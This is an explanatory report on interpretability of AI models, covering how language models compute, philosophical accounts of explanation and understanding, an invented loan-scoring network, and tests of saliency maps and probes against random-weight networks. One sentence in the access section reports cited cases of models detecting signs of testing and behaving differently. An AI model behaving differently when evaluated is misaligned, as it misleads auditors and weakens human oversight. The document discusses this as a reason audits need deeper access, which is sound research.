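# Understanding AI models by inspection: what counts as understanding, and what current interpretability methods can show

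## What can a person look at in an AI system?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs, in terms people can follow. Most current work concerns large language models, which take in and produce text and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. With the right access, a person can read such a model's answer, read the reasoning it wrote before answering, and print every number it computed, but may still be unable to tell how it arrived at the answer.

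Good answers are weak evidence that a model uses a good method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give identical answers on a test while computing them in quite different ways, one by a method that works on new cases and the other by a shortcut that fails on them.

Researchers have looked inside neural networks since at least 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that single units could learn to encode recognisable concepts. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what an image classifier had learned and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in the deeper ones. Work by Chris Olah and colleagues around 2020 grew into *mechanistic* interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts.

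### How a language model turns text into an answer

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next piece of a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words lower probabilities. A program then picks one word (usually a likely one), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" was added, the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. An answer of a few hundred words takes a few hundred runs, which stop when the model produces a special token that marks the end.

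A language model processes text in pieces called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. When a user types a question, the software puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it, cuts the whole text into tokens, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

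Those lists then pass through a *transformer*, the type of neural network that nearly all current language models use. A transformer is a stack of layers. One open model, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for every position in the text. This running list of numbers at each position is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write one layer's work as

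$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. An *activation* is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input.

*Attention*, one of the two terms a layer adds, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a mixture of what those positions hold in those proportions. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. Since a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, only the last position has access to the whole text, and the prediction of the next token comes from there.

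The other term, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the position's numbers into a longer list, passes each entry through a simple function, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a *neuron*, a hidden unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function. In the original transformer the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

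After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more table of numbers, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with LN for a rescaling step:

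$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

None of these steps is hard to follow, but there are a great many of them. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream of the 32-layer model above contains about 4 million numbers after each layer and about 131 million in all, not counting neuron activations.

The *weights*, the fixed numbers by which each part multiplies its inputs, turn this general machinery into a model that can translate or do arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Training sets the weights, first by having the model predict the next token in existing text, over trillions of tokens. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Later stages train the model on example instructions with good responses, on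 pairs of answers where people (or another model) have marked the better one, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

Developers choose the data, the architecture and the rule for adjusting the weights, but as Barez and colleagues note, they don't specify what the model learns. Nobody writes the procedure the finished model follows when it answers a question about Darwin.

### The output, the reasoning text and the internal computation

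The output is the answer itself, and it is what most people see and judge.

Many models also produce a *chain of thought*, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. Users once had to elicit it by putting worked examples in the prompt, but developers now train models to produce it by default. The model generates this text one token at a time, and each token joins the text on which later tokens depend, so later steps can use what the reasoning contains. But the chain of thought is not a record of the computation that produced it. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a sum about pizza slices, the model writes that two large pizzas of 16 slices each make 32 slices. This gives a good reason to believe the number but does not describe what the layers did to produce the token "32".

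Third, a person can look at the model's internal computation. This consists of the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, and the activations, which the model computes anew for each input.

What a person can look at in an AI system depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access to weights and activations. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to the development process, including data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor who has the weights typically still does not get the training data.

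| | User of a closed model | Outside auditor with the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of thought | As much as the provider chooses to show | In full | In full |
| Weights and activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and internal test results | No | Only if the developer shares them | Yes |

If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can examine what is in the second column as well as the first. The developer of a closed model decides who can do this.

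More access to a model allows more tests, and Casper and colleagues list stronger attacks, closer interpretation, and further training to see what the model can be made to do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* still treats black-box access as the essential minimum, partly on the grounds that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Current models don't justify that guarantee. Barez and colleagues cite several cases in which models detected signs of testing and behaved differently, so the outputs an auditor samples may differ from those users get.

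### A network small enough to read in full

A person can see everything in a model and still not follow it. Size is only part of the reason, because even a very small network can be hard to follow.

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969, but a network with two hidden units can. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give suitable weights. Both hidden units multiply both inputs by 1 and add up the results. The first then adds 0 and the second adds −1 (these added constants are called biases), and each applies ReLU. The output unit multiplies the first hidden value by 1 and the second by −2, and adds them with a bias of 0:

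$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone receives this network without a label. They have all nine numbers: six weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2) and three biases (0, −1 and 0). They can compute every activation by hand, but the description "exactly one input is 1" is not among those numbers. To find it, they have to run all four possible inputs, notice the pattern, and supply the concept themselves. That takes a minute for this network, but nobody can run a language model on every text it might receive.

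The rule also covers fewer inputs than the numbers do, because the network accepts values other than 0 and 1. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1; inputs of 2 and 0 give 0; and inputs of 3 and 0 give −1. For non-negative inputs, the output depends only on their sum. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily, passing 0 again when the sum reaches 2. "Exclusive-or" correctly describes the output for the four pairs of 0s and 1s, but someone who knew only that name couldn't predict the output for other inputs.

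These weights came from a textbook. Weights produced by training are harder to read, even in a network of nearly the same size. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then checked every possible sub-network. They found 85 that reproduce the behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each had 535.8 ways of labelling its units as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that fit the activations. So even with every number in the network visible, there were tens of thousands of candidate accounts of how it worked, most of them incompatible with one another.

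I would not apply that figure to language models, and neither do Méloux and colleagues, who stress that their networks are toys. When they trained one network to compute several gates at once, the count fell, so a network that computes more may have fewer rival accounts. But wider networks trained on a single gate had far more of them.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Here, an *explanation* is an account of why a model gave an output or behaves as it does. It can be true or false whether or not anyone understands it.

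A *local* explanation concerns a single output. For the inputs 1 and 1, the little network gives 0 because the second hidden unit's value of 1, multiplied by −2, cancels the first unit's 2. A *global* explanation concerns behaviour over a range of inputs. On zeros and ones, for example, the network gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Barez and colleagues describe a similar division in research on language models, where some studies trace how a model reached its decision on one query and others look for the parts that support an ability across many queries. A local explanation can be correct and still be little help with other inputs. The one for 1 and 1 does not by itself show what the network will do with 0 and 1.

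Another explanation of the same network predicts all four outputs but is false. In this explanation, the first hidden unit picks up the first input, the second hidden unit picks up the second, and the output unit checks whether they differ. Many people would design the network that way. In the actual network, each hidden unit weights the two inputs equally, so the hidden values for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are identical, and after that layer the network retains no trace of which input was the 1.

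That explanation is *plausible*, because it sounds right to people, but it is not *faithful*, because it does not match what the model actually computes. The distinction is standard in the field, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a system with an added component that writes a justification for each decision and was trained on justifications written by people. This training makes the text convincing but does not ensure that it reflects how the system decided. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a decision has legal consequences.

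"Faithful" has a weaker and a stronger sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that give the same outputs as the model from explanations whose intermediate steps match the model's. The false explanation about comparing two inputs passes the weaker test on all four cases but fails the stronger one. Only the stronger sense is useful to someone who wants to know how the model reached an answer, so the rest of this report uses "faithful" in that sense.

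*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because a model's decision-making is not directly observable. Researchers rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also right that observations of a neural network are exact and experiments on it perfectly repeatable. The two claims are compatible because anyone with the weights can observe each multiplication, but still has to work out what those multiplications amount to in terms a person could use, and can get this wrong.

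Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the situation to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom but had no science of the larger system. Better measurement would not help this physicist much. When does looking at a model amount to understanding it, and what should that understanding let a person do that they could not do before?

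## What counts as understanding a model?

A woman applies for a loan. The bank's software feeds forty items from her application and credit record into a neural network with 10,000 weights, which gives her a score of 45. The bank lends to people who score 50 or more, so the software rejects her application.

The case is invented, which makes it possible to say exactly what the network does. Suppose that training has left it giving every applicant the score

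$$s = 100 - 2\max(0,\ u - 30) - 15a$$

where $u$ is the percentage of their card limit that they are using and $a$ is the number of credit accounts they opened in the past year. She is using 50 per cent of her limit and opened one account, so she loses 40 points for the card and 15 for the account. Income is among the forty items, but its effects cancel out inside the network and it changes nobody's score. Nobody at the bank knows this. They have the 10,000 weights, and the formula appears nowhere among them.

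### A true explanation and a false one

She asks why she was refused. The bank could print all the weights and her forty items, and show that multiplying and adding them in the right order gives 45. That answer would be true and complete, but she would understand the refusal no better than before.

Or an employee could guess that her income was too low. This explanation is false, but it is simple and fits what she already believes about banks. She may well think she understands, then spend a year getting a pay rise that leaves her score at 45.

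Philosophers of science have several standard accounts of explanation, and according to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), the printout satisfies them. On the oldest of these, Carl Hempel's, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. Here the weights serve as the laws and her forty items as the facts, and the score can be deduced from them. The paper's main claim is that complexity cannot stop something from being an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one premise, it also follows from ten thousand smaller premises that together imply that one. Understanding, however, depends partly on the person, and a radiologist may not be able to follow what an engineer can, so "you can explain things you cannot understand".

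In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez denies that the printout explains anything. He argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well. That is a reason to doubt that the training data single out one setting, but anyone who has the file can see which setting the bank is using. His better objection is that Hempel's laws must be general, and a list of weights only states particular facts about one artefact. This objection affects whether the printout counts as an "explanation" more than it affects the applicant, since both sides agree that the printout gives her no understanding.

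The guess about income is a problem of the opposite kind, because people are bad at noticing that they don't understand how something works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote out step by step how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and later researchers found it in experts as well as novices.

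Several things may contribute to the illusion. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes a "folk understanding bias", in which a simplistic explanation makes people feel they understand something complex. People may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, and wants instructions rather than an account of short-range radio. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

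The procedure in these experiments is easy to apply to neural networks, though none of the experiments involved them. We could ask the applicant to say, step by step, how a low income led to a score of 45, or what someone with twice her income would have scored. After trying, she would probably no longer feel that she understood. So the test of understanding has to be something other than the feeling.

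### Grasping the causes or being able to use them

Some philosophers hold that understanding something means *grasping* a correct explanation of it. Michael Strevens describes grasping as a particular psychological state, and Kareem Khalifa describes it as a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt this view for neural networks.

Grasping why something happens takes more than knowing its cause. Henk de Regt, whom Páez follows, imagines a student who is asked why global warming happens and answers "Because of the increase of CO2 in the atmosphere". She is right, but she understands only if she can connect CO2 to warming, which takes some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Similarly, if the bank truthfully told the applicant that her card balance and her new account were the causes, she still would not know how the two combine, or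 that the balance stops mattering below 30 per cent.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw on Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is closely related to compression. A good explanation is much shorter than the data, and a person can regenerate the data from it. A person can use the one-line formula to calculate every score the network will ever give. But shortness alone isn't enough, since zipping a document makes it shorter without helping anyone understand it better.

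"Grasp" remains a vague word, and a rival group of philosophers replaces it with something observable. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski equate understanding with the ability to correctly infer what would have happened if things had been different and what would bring about a desired change. Páez extends this to AI and counts other successes too, such as repairing a system, building a simplified model of it, or gaming it. One advantage of this view is that an examiner can test someone's understanding by asking questions and marking the answers, without having to guess what is going on in the person's head.

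Someone can predict a model's outputs correctly without understanding the model. A clerk with a copy of the network, for example, could run any application through it and predict every score perfectly. The clerk would not meet De Regt's condition that, to find a theory intelligible, a scientist must be able to recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating skills from mere abilities. Good eyesight is an ability that gives nobody an understanding of what they see, whereas finding tumours in X-rays is a skill that a radiologist has to learn and can direct. The clerk's predictions rely on the copy of the network, not on any skill in reasoning about it.

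If understanding something means being skilled at using it, the standards for understanding can differ between people and periods. De Regt points out that in the seventeenth century only a mechanics based on bodies pushing on one another counted as intelligible, while in the eighteenth century, after Newton, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. When a neural network is used to assess loan applications, a rejected applicant needs to know how to get a loan next time, and the engineer who maintains the network needs to know what to change if it goes wrong. Both may understand the network, to different degrees and for different purposes.

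Neither view works well alone. If someone's grasp of a model never shows in what they can do, we can't distinguish it from the illusion of understanding that Rozenblit and Keil found. But someone can perform well on familiar cases and still be wrong about how the model works, as could happen with the exclusive-or network.

### Transparent in what respect, and to whom?

Computer scientists have more often asked what a model would have to be like for people to understand it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word "interpretable" for several different properties, and separated three kinds of transparency:

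- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.
- *Decomposability*: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The formula for the loan score is simulatable, but the network that computes it is not. At ten seconds per multiplication, working through 10,000 weights by hand would take about 28 hours and give the applicant only the number 45. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

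Decomposability can mislead even in a linear model, where each weight seems to show how strongly one input affects the result. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The bank has no algorithmic transparency, because it cannot prove that the threshold will still be at 30 per cent if it retrains the network next month.

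Researchers still use Lipton's scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three properties. All three are properties of the model or its training, but one person may be able to follow a model that another cannot. Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, defined opacity relative to a person. A process is *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if they do not know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that what counts as relevant depends on what the person wants to find out. If an engineer discovers the formula, the network becomes transparent to them on the question of who gets a loan, but it remains opaque on the question of why training put the threshold at 30.

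Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that scientists often have good reason to insist on transparency. Humphreys, by contrast, thought that where opacity cannot be removed, they should stop insisting on it and improve their models by trial and error. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, can keep only 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and some of them objected to using a neural network to select them. Creel also thinks that partial transparency is often possible where full transparency is not, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm the system follows, *structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

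In the loan case, someone can have one of these without the others. Someone who has the formula has functional transparency. To get structural transparency, they would have to find out which of the 10,000 weights produce the threshold and how. Neither would reveal a mistake in the applicant's file. Suppose she owes 2,500 on a card with a limit of 10,000, but the credit agency has recorded the limit as 5,000. She is using 25 per cent of her limit and should have scored 85. The network worked as usual, so only someone who examined this run, with its data, could tell her what went wrong.

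### What a mechanistic explanation has to contain

If understanding includes grasping how causes produce effects, some true explanations don't provide it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be *model-level*, which means it explains the network and not the larger software system around it. It must be *ontic*, which means it refers only to things that really exist. Their counterexample is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, which fails because there is no aether. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, which means it gives every step from cause to effect. Saying that all metals expand when heated doesn't meet this condition because it cites a law without describing the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate harder and move further apart. It must also be *falsifiable*, which means some possible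 result would show it to be wrong.

The applicant could hear many explanations that fail at least one condition:

| Explanation | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| "The bank's cut-off is 50." | Model-level: the bank's software applies the cut-off after the network has finished |
| "The network sensed that you are a reckless person." | Ontic: the network has no such sense |
| "People in your postcode usually score low." | Causal-mechanistic: this is a correlation |
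| "The network is there to keep the bank's losses down." | Causal-mechanistic: this is a purpose |
| "Something about your file counted against you." | Falsifiable: hardly any result could contradict it |

Now suppose an engineer traces the score through the network and reports how it lost points. The applicant's card use of 50 per cent gives one hidden unit a value of 20, and the unit's outgoing weight of −2 turns this into a loss of 40 points. Another path takes off 15 for the new account. This explanation meets all four conditions. It accounts for the score of 45 but not for the refusal, because the people who chose the cut-off score of 50 are not part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit of the approach, since people deal with whole systems and the explanations cover only the model inside.

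The conditions also don't require an explanation to be true. If the engineer had mistaken the card input for the income input, the report would have had the same form but been false.

How detailed an explanation of a model should be depends on what the researcher is trying to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise reject the idea that every network has one true breakdown into parts. Biologists similarly find mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules.

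*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many instead assume informally that activations encode features, that layers combine features in circuits, and that these circuits carry out algorithms people can follow at some level. The paper describes the field as largely qualitative. The four conditions are therefore one proposal, and two researchers can both claim to have found a mechanism but mean different things by it.

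Even if researchers agreed on a definition, people might not be able to understand an explanation that met it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the project rests on a conjecture, which they do not try to prove, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. If a network relied heavily on concepts that no person could learn, nobody could understand the true mechanistic explanation of its outputs. The loan network avoids this problem only because the example gives it concepts that banks already use.

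### Can a false simplification give understanding?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that someone who cannot understand an explanation already has one and should ask instead for an *interpretation*, which is a second explanation derived from the first that is easier to understand. One way to make an interpretation is to cover fewer cases. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, "the output equals the input" is a simpler account that is correct for positive numbers. Another way is to approximate the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs.

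Suppose the bank, still unaware of the formula, studies applicants who use more than 30 per cent of their card limit and fits a simple model to their scores. It gets

$$s' = 160 - 2u - 15a$$

The simplified model matches the network's scores exactly for these applicants, but it gives everyone else scores that are too high. For example, a man who uses 10 per cent of his credit limit and has opened four accounts scores 40 with the network and gets no loan, but the simplified model gives him 80.

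Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who advocates using simple models in the first place, holds that explanations of this sort "must be wrong". She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. This argument has a gap, because the one-line loan formula matches every output of the network. But that example is deliberately simple, and a short account of a real network will usually leave something out.

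Catherine Elgin argues that an account can provide understanding without being strictly true, as long as it is "true enough". Physicists understand gases through a law that treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, though they know that real molecules take up space and attract one another. Will Fleisher (2022) applies this idea to AI. He argues that a simplified model built to explain a network resembles the idealised models of science, which misrepresent their subjects and still provide real understanding of them. He is replying to critics who call such a model a mere rationalisation because it works quite differently inside from the network. Páez agrees, and thinks a small decision tree that stands in for a network can show a person how the inputs combine. Philosophers who tie understanding to use disagree about whether it must rest on truths. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think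 it should, while de Regt asks only that a theory be intelligible, consistent and adequate to the evidence.

"Your income was too low" is also a false simplification, so this defence needs a way to exclude it. With $s'$, a person can work out the right score for anyone above 30 per cent and correctly predict the effect of paying off part of the balance. The income explanation leads to wrong answers to nearly every what-if question, including the one the applicant cares about. But $s'$ is safe only for someone who knows its range. An adviser who didn't know it would tell her to keep paying off her card to raise her score long after further payments had stopped making a difference.

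A true statement about a single case may not show how the model treats other cases. "If you had been using 47 per cent of your limit, you would have got the loan" is true and useful, since the applicant would have scored 51. Páez objects that people learn from such statements how to change the output but not why it changes. The applicant could not infer from this one what would happen to her brother, who uses 20 per cent of his limit and has opened three accounts.

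### Is understanding the model what people need?

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, and can often get that in another way. To check whether the bank's network treats women worse than men, for example, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores, without examining the network's internals. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's point about alternatives compelling, but reply that it gives no reason to stop defining interpretability. This reply doesn't challenge Krishnan's practical claim.

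Kästner and Crook offer a stronger argument, that testers cannot try everything. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with their accompanying text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. Anyone could have tested CLIP with paper labels, but they would have needed a reason to try. Krishnan is right about questions that people can state in advance, such as the one about men and women. For other questions, knowing something about the mechanism helps people decide what to test.

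Emily Sullivan asks what scientists can learn about the world from a machine-learning model. She thinks the obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the pattern the model has found to the thing scientists want to understand, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this problem *link uncertainty*. A case Lipton describes illustrates it. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew every detail of how the model reached its predictions could still conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, a mistake that could kill patients.

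The loan case has the same gap. The applicant owes 2,500 on a limit of 5,000. If she persuades the card company to raise the limit to 5,500, she will be using about 45 per cent of it, her score will rise to 54, and she will get the loan without owing any less. Lipton notes that real credit scores can be raised this way. By Páez's standard she has shown that she understands the network, since gaming a system is a sign of understanding it. But she has learned nothing about who repays loans, and her new score is no better evidence than the old one that she will repay hers.

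Sullivan is right that understanding a model differs from understanding the world through it, and that inspecting the network does little for the second without outside evidence. But people have to notice a pattern before they can look for evidence about it. For example, someone has to discover that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death before anyone can ask why asthma would have that effect.

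### Four abilities

Together, these philosophers' accounts suggest a complete test of whether a person understands a model, though no single account provides one. The test covers four abilities, which a person can have to different degrees.

Someone who understands a model can *predict its output on new cases*. This criterion comes from Lipton's simulatability and from de Regt, whose condition rules out simply running a copy of the model. For example, someone who understands the loan network can say that an applicant who uses 40 per cent of their credit limit and has opened two accounts will score exactly 50 and get the loan.

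People who understand a model can *say what would change its output*, which Kuorikoski and Ylikoski call what-if reasoning. Someone can predict a model's outputs without being able to do this. An employee who notices that most refused applicants rent their homes may predict refusals quite well, but buying a house would not change an applicant's result. The ability also includes knowing which changes, such as a pay rise, would make no difference.

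They can *name the mechanism*. This requirement comes from the philosophers who require a grasp of how causes produce effects, and from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a mechanistic explanation. Creel's structural transparency is much the same requirement. The applicant doesn't need this ability if she only wants a loan, but an engineer who has to move the threshold from 30 to 40 per cent without changing anything else does, because the formula does not show which weights to alter.

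And they *know where the explanation stops holding*. Elgin's and Fleisher's defence of simplification depends on this, as the example of the adviser with the formula $s'$ shows. Heck's *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists can uncover their own illusions by treating every explanation as provisional and stating it precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. The bank would do this by writing down what $s'$ predicts for applicants who use less than 30 per cent of their limit before looking up what the network gave them.

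## How can an explanation of a model be shown to be wrong?

The simplified loan formula $s'$ was easy to test because it predicts a number for every applicant, which anyone can compare with the network's number. Many explanations of neural networks don't make such definite predictions. They are pictures with some areas highlighted, or labels for groups of neurons, and people accept them because they make sense. One way to test such an explanation is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. If the result is just as convincing, the original explanation provides very little information about what the first network learned.

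### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. When a classifier labels a photograph as a bird, for example, the map might light up the head and beak. Saliency maps belong to a wider group of methods called *feature attribution*, which give each part of an input a score for its contribution. The simplest score is the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

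which is the rate at which the output $S$ changes as one part of the input $x$ changes slightly. For the loan applicant, the gradient is −2 for each percentage point of card use, −15 for each new account and 0 for income. For her brother, who uses only 20 per cent of his limit, the gradient for card use is 0, so even this correct explanation is a local one.

Raw gradients of photographs look noisy, and researchers developed other methods that give cleaner pictures. *Guided backpropagation*, for instance, sets negative values to zero as it works back from the network's output to its input.

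Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, working back block by block from the output until nothing it had learned was left, and redrew the maps at each stage. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed the same throughout. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

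In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. Their network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0, as if the shape of the digit had led the network to its answer.

Some methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of weights had been randomized. But the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the gradient is multiplied by the pixel's value. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is, and any gradient will trace a white digit on a black background.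 *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

Other researchers responded by improving the methods and questioning the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the multiplication method so that the digit's shape disappears from the map when the network was trained on randomised data. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) describes a 2021 study by Yona and Greenfeld, who found that the test's results depend on the data, so it should not be the only basis for comparing methods. They did not reject the idea behind it. A method that fails cannot be explaining what the network learned, but a pass means only that the map depends on the weights in some way, so a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass.

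### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty gives a positive result by chance.

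*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this with BERT, an older language model. With random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis found many correlations between BERT's activations and whether a review was positive. A standard correction would remove these. The paper's other experiments use *probes*, small classifiers that read a piece of information from activations, and here the correction is no help. The comparison that matters is with the same probe on 100 copies of the network with random weights:

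$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{100 + 1}$$

On 1,000 sentences, probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer. The test found no significant difference between them and probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in the later layers. A random network still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different numbers, and a probe can learn which is which. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model worked it out.

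The same control can also support a claim. A probe can read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small open model. The embeddings of the place names alone account for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. By the final layers, this falls to about 38 per cent if the layers have random weights, but rises slightly if they are trained. The trained model's result there is far outside the range of the random copies, so training the layers improves what the probe can read.

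Newer methods have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few *features*, or properties the model may represent. It used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled per autoencoder, a second language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. The second model then had to use the description to tell words correctly marked as activating the feature from words wrongly marked.

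In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance. But features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "tasks", which made them easy to describe accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers covered a wider range of words, and some still had accurate descriptions.

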